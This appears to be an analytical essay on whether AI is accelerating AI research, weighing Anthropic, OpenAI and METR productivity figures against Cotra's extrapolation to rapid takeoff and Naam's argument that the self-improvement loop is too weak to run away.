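Companies and surveys have also tried to measure the gain in each researcher's output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the gain is still large. If each line is as good as it used to be, all the standard economic models Kwa considered imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. As a simple illustration, if output rises with the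 cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code means twice the output.

In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the wording. If speed means the number of tasks finished, the average task became worth about half to two-thirds of what it was before. This would happen if people spent the time saved on less important work, such as the experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to skip. The comparison is rough because it combines two medians and relies on self-reports.

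Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in October 2026. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected to the company's reliance on a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. None of these figures measures whether the experiments were well chosen.

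### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter, a direct measure of throughput, reached its highest level in August since records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with greater use of coding agents, but also that its available compute had grown significantly. So even the rise in throughput may be due as much to added compute as to AI.

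Agents also removed delays. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Coding, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had all grown since January. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

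The share of text that agents write is a poor measure of their influence. A decision to switch projects can fit in a sentence, while the code that carries it out may run to thousands of lines. If agents had begun making such decisions, their share of the text would hardly have changed. OpenAI's statement about who sets priorities is better evidence, although it doesn't show how often researchers simply accept an agent's suggestion.

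OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, though The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) could give the impression that agents now do nearly half of all such work. Changes in what researchers delegate can also distort the trend. The success rate would rise if researchers had learned which tasks agents do well, and fall if they had grown confident enough to hand over harder ones.

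This success rate also differs from the hit rate of a research loop, which is the share of ideas that work. OpenAI counts an agent as successful if it does what the researcher asked. An agent that set up and ran 100 experiments perfectly, and found that all 100 ideas failed, would have a success rate of 100 percent and a hit rate of zero. The doubling from 23 to 46 percent means that researchers can get more experiments done with less supervision.

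Success rates vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If a project needed one task of each kind and their outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided about 20 percent of the time. Longer tasks also need more human intervention. In the September figures, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

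In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, for security reasons. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss because those models already used far more processors in total. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which is when research taste matters most. The figures don't show whether the replacements were as useful as the work they replaced.

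### Public records of discoveries

Discoveries outside the companies are easier to examine. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration due to language models. These records list successes but rarely failures. If mathematicians with AI systems attempt 100 times as many open problems, the number of solutions can rise steeply even if the success rate stays the same or falls. A count of discoveries can show that AI has sped up a field, but telling whether the gain came from more attempts or better-directed ones would also require a count of attempts.

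### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. The argument has three steps.

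- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If only software has accelerated, it must have more than doubled its pace to double the pace of the whole, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
- Finding better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has kept to its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
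- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

We can check the first step with round numbers. If training compute and software efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. At twice that pace, it grows ninefold every six months, or 81-fold a year. Training compute still only triples, so software has to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one.

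A tenfold speed-up here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, called this "serial labor acceleration" and described even a fourfold value as very unlikely at the time. Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in polls.

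The second step depends on how AI helps. The AI Futures Model multiplies taste by the number of experiments, so if AI made each experiment three times as productive, software progress would triple without anyone working faster. The same measured doubling could therefore come from work that is ten times faster, experiments that are roughly three times as productive, or some of each. Tadepalli's point about research compute also weakens this step, because if the compute for experiments had also grown to three times its old trend, labour would only have had to triple.

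Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the researchers who build still better AI. A naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. To illustrate, suppose the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles again after every year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and all ten years' worth takes slightly less than one year. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, ten years' worth takes five years.

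### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Naam (2026) expects AI to keep improving very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so sustaining progress takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace.

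One way to interpret that estimate is as the fraction of each capability gain that comes back as a further gain. A loop sustains itself when the whole gain comes back. If a loop would have to be five times as strong to sustain itself, only a fifth comes back, so an initial gain of 1 leads to a second of 0.2, a third of 0.04 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.25. If it would have to be ten times as strong, the limit is 1.11. Cunningham and colleagues' results put the loop much closer to sustaining itself. Their estimate of how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research productivity would have to rise by only about two-thirds to reach the threshold.

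Part of Naam's case was that progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, undermines this in Anthropic's case. The public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of unreleased models made that reading harder to defend. The rest of Naam's argument doesn't depend on a steady pace, since a loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a temporary speed-up. Naam also says that he could be wrong and that the question needs better data.

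Cotra and Naam agree that AI already helps to improve AI and that improvements get harder to find. They disagree about whether each gain in capability will speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. That is the condition for acceleration in models of takeoff. A measured doubling of the pace doesn't establish that the condition holds, because it shows how much AI helps now rather than how much more the next model will help.

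Under the assumptions in Cotra's second step, each further doubling of software progress without extra compute takes four times as much labour. For Cotra's extrapolation to hold, today's tenfold speed-up would therefore have to grow to 40-fold and then 160-fold. Faster coding alone is unlikely to achieve this, because it doesn't shorten training runs. Without many more chips, the laboratory would have to learn more from each unit of experiment compute, either by running tests that use less compute or by making steadily better choices.

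Naam's conclusion could hold even if AI's proposals were ten times as good as blind guesses, because the loop could still be too weak if the next model's proposals were only slightly better. Two findings fit this view: people control the priorities at OpenAI, and agents in Epoch AI's October test fell far short of a training method that people had invented. But the compute multiplier in TasteVal doubled about every three months, which is the kind of growth Cotra's extrapolation depends on, though people had chosen the tasks for their quick, checkable results.

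Another year of measurements could help decide between them. If Anthropic's models keep improving but its pace stays at about twice the old one, new improvements will have become harder to find, offsetting what the better models added. If the pace reaches four times the old one, the answer will depend on how much compute Anthropic used for experiments. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have provided part of that figure, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.
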